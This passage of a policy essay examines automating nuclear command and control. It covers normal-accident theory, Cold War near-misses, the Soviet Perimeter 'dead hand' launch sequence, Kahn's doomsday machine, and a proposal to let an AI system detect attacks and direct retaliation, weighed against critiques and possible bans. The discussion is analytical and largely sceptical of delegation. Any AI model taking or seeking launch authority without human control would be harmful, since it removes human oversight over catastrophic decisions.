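2. B sees this and goes to level four.
3. A goes to level five.
4. B goes to level five.

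Four moves take both countries from the lowest alert to the highest, even though both programs have met their specifications. People could make the same mistake, as armies did when they mobilised against each other in 1914, but they would take longer and might ask why the other side had moved.

A learned model would not solve this problem. Its rule would be harder for a rival to read, but also harder for its owners to predict, and it might do no better in a situation unlike anything in its training data.

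### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, so small faults can combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators cannot quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, which means that one step follows another so fast that operators have little time to intervene.

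On this theory, adding a safeguard can make a system less safe because it introduces more parts that can interact. Perrow gives the example of the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where designers had added metal plates as a safety measure. In 1966 one of the plates came loose, blocked the coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt. Leveson similarly argues, on engineering grounds, that reliable parts can still interact unsafely.

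In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on American nuclear forces and found a series of close calls, several of them caused by safeguards. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove towards the runway flashing the car's lights to stop them.

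Three days later, a radar in New Jersey gave a false warning of a missile on its way to Florida. The operators had been running a test tape of just such an attack when a satellite came into view. The Air Force had added the radar, hurriedly turning it towards Cuba, to give more warning.

Other researchers were more hopeful. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres that did dangerous work with very few accidents. They credited leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training and a culture in which even junior staff could stop an operation. Their work became known as high-reliability theory.

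Supporters of this view can point out that none of Sagan's incidents led to a nuclear explosion. Perrow's theory is also hard to disprove, because a system without a disaster may not have had one yet. Sagan had expected the evidence to favor high-reliability theory but concluded that Perrow's fitted it better. Luck had played a part, and secrecy and the fear of blame had kept the armed forces from learning from their mistakes.

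The Space Shuttle gives some support to each side. Leveson praises its flight software, which was complex for its time but had extraordinarily few errors in flight because it was developed very carefully. But Leveson also lists the loss of the shuttle Columbia among disasters caused as much by organisational failings as by technical ones, so good software did not make the rest of the programme safe.

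High reliability also takes practice, and better software could leave staff with less of it. Carrier crews get practice by landing aircraft every day. American warning staff have never seen a real nuclear attack, but the thousands of routine conferences they held around 1980 gave them practice at ruling one out. If software filtered out nearly all the harmless events, the staff might face their first difficult case in the middle of a crisis. Exercises could replace some of that experience, though people usually know when they are in an exercise.

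### What Perimeter was built to do

Automatic retaliation is the hardest case because it combines all these worries. It gives a machine the most serious decision there is, at a time when nobody may be left to overrule it. The Soviet Perimeter system is the nearest real example, and public accounts of it differ. The journalist Nicholas Thompson explained it in an interview on KPBS (2009). Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, adds details of the sensors and crew, and Podvig of the launch order. Together they suggest this sequence:

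1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for flashes, ground tremors and pressure waves from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they find any, the system checks whether it can still reach the high command. If it can, it stands down.
4. If it cannot, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a bunker. Beudot puts the number at three officers.
5. The crew fires command missiles, which transmit the launch order directly to missile silos.
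6. The surviving missiles launch.

The main dispute is over the fourth step. Lowther and McGiffin quote the journalist David Hoffman's description of Perimeter as "ultrafast and automated" once the leaders had given the order. Thompson said a junior official would make the decision. According to Podvig, nobody outside knows how much freedom the crew had. Soviet planners discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s but never put it into operation. It would have come on only in a tense period, with a warning to the enemy.

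Accounts also differ on why the Soviet Union built Perimeter. Thompson held that it was meant to keep Soviet leaders from launching on a false warning. The sceptical interviewer asked why Moscow would keep a deterrent secret. Thompson answered that it was not a classic deterrent, and that the Americans might have found a way to disable or trick it. Podvig describes Perimeter more simply, as one of several backups in case an attack destroyed the normal chain of command, and both accounts could be true.

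Perimeter apparently still exists. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, a translated report from the Russian news agency Interfax, says that Russia has modernised it. The report also quotes Viktor Yesin, who led the missile forces' main staff in the 1990s, as saying that Russia would have to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strikes if the United States placed missiles in Europe. If Yesin is right, having Perimeter does not guarantee that Russian leaders would wait for an attack before launching.

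### The deterrence case and the answers to it

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, took the argument for automatic retaliation to its extreme. He imagined a "doomsday machine", a computer connected to sensors across the United States that would destroy all human life if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. It would be a strong deterrent because it would be frightening, cheap and almost certain to respond. Kahn rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone.

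Lowther and McGiffin's proposal is less extreme but still drastic. They argue that new Russian and Chinese weapons leave American leaders too little time, since a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive within six minutes of launch. The president could instead choose responses in advance, and an AI system would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces. They acknowledge that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat rather than only react to the loss of the leadership.

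They also discuss three alternatives: forces that can survive a first strike, such as missiles that move by road or rail; a policy of striking first if intelligence indicates a coming attack; and placing American missiles close enough to give rivals the same short warning, in the hope that they will negotiate. They are not firmly committed to AI and say their main concern is the shrinking time to respond. They also admit that AI has a serious weakness here, because it cannot practise nuclear war over and over the way a program can practise Go.

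O'Brien denies that warning time is shrinking much. Over a long distance, Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives more warning. The Poseidon underwater drone can threaten coasts but could not reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Submarines with cruise missiles are a real danger to Washington, but have been for decades. O'Brien also argues that a system that reacts to every gap in its data may launch by mistake, while one that tolerates gaps may not respond to a surprise attack any better than people would.

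There are simpler ways to make retaliation likely. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, spare communication links, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if their government is gone. Britain already uses such letters. They leave the decision with people who have time to confirm that their country has been destroyed.

### What flawless code would change

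For a system like the one people describe as Perimeter, engineers could write an exact rule and prove that the program follows it:

G (Launch → (Enabled ∧ Explosions ∧ Silence))

The program would launch only if leaders had switched it on, sensors had reported explosions and headquarters had stopped answering. Guaranteeing this would be valuable, because a coding error in such a system could end civilisation. But a network failure could also stop headquarters from answering, and detecting explosions does not identify who caused them. If terrorists destroyed the capital with a nuclear bomb during a crisis, all three conditions could be met, and the program would launch at a country that had not attacked, even if its code had no errors.

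Proof would establish less about Lowther and McGiffin's system, which would have to recognise an attack before any explosion. Nobody can define exactly what every attack looks like, so engineers could prove that the program chose the response the president had approved for each type of attack, but not that it had identified the attack correctly.

A rough calculation shows how safe an automatic system would have to be. Let *a* be the chance that an enemy attacks during a crisis, *r* the share of those attacks that the system would deter, and *e* the chance that it launches by mistake. If an attack and a mistaken launch are equally bad, the system is worth having only when:

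*ra* > *e*

If the chance of attack during a crisis is one in 1,000 and the system would deter half of all attacks, the chance of a mistaken launch over the whole crisis must be below one in 2,000 for the system to reduce the overall risk. The limit would be much stricter for the United States, where the system would probably deter few additional attacks because submarines at sea already threaten retaliation. Flawless code reduces the chance of a mistaken launch only by removing coding errors, which are one of several possible causes.

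### The software or the policy

The same approach helps to separate what software does from what governments do with it. The rate of launches on false warnings is the number of serious false warnings a year multiplied by the share that people fail to catch. Better software reduces the number of warnings, and a policy that leaves less time for checking increases the share that people miss. With invented figures, a launch on a false warning would occur on average:

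| | People check carefully and miss 1 in 1,000 | People have little time and miss 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Old software, one serious false warning a year | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 10 years |
| Better software, one every ten years | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 100 years |

The better software makes a launch ten times less likely whether the government keeps the checking or cuts it. It raises the risk only if it leads the government to cut the checking, which would increase the rate of launches from one in 1,000 years to one in 100. If the government would have cut the checking anyway, for example because it feared faster missiles, the better software still lowers the risk.

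At worst, people would miss every false warning. In this example, software that gave fewer than one false warning in 1,000 years would therefore be safer than today's arrangement even if nobody checked the warnings. But no test could show that a warning system was that reliable, and many false warnings come from correct code.

The critics' case therefore depends on a causal claim. Maven shows that armed forces cut staff when software allows it, but it is a conventional system with far lower stakes. The Soviet leaders refused the fully automatic mode, so a government can build part of such a system without handing over the decision.

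### Would a ban on delegation hold?

If the policy is the problem, governments could keep the software and ban letting a computer decide to launch. They would lose very little, because coded locks, checks on messages and more reliable command links all work without that delegation. AI could still help analysts. O'Brien recalls that in 1962 American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Software might have connected them in time to warn the officers planning to invade.

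A ban on automatic launch would not stop people from deferring to a warning, so it would need other rules to support it. For instance, warning staff could keep a separate display of the raw sensor data, and governments could set a minimum number of people who must examine that data.

Keeping the ban in a crisis would be harder. In the calculation above, if a leader comes to put the chance of attack at one in ten, the acceptable chance of a mistaken launch rises from one in 2,000 to one in 20. Automatic retaliation therefore looks most attractive when tension is highest and mistakes are probably most likely. If the system were already built and only had to be switched on, leaders would be strongly tempted to use it.

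A stronger ban would forbid building the system at all. If no computer can reach the launch controls without going through human operators, a leader who wanted to change that would have to order new equipment and code, then either certify them or knowingly skip the checks, and the crisis might end before this was done. High-assurance methods could support this ban, because engineers can prove that the launch program accepts input only from human operators, and inspectors can check the wiring.

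McGuire expects the rule to weaken after the first nuclear weapon explodes. McGuire told ChinaTalk that a human must make the decision to use nuclear weapons first, but after that "all bets are off", and AI might make many decisions, possibly including some about using nuclear weapons. McGuire would still oppose fully autonomous nuclear weapons for now, because they may offer little military advantage. But the decisions after first use could determine whether a war stops at a few explosions or destroys whole countries, so a ban that covered only the first decision would leave out some of the most important ones.

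A ban on computers would also not stop a frightened leader from delegating launch authority to people. A president can give a general that authority in a telephone call.
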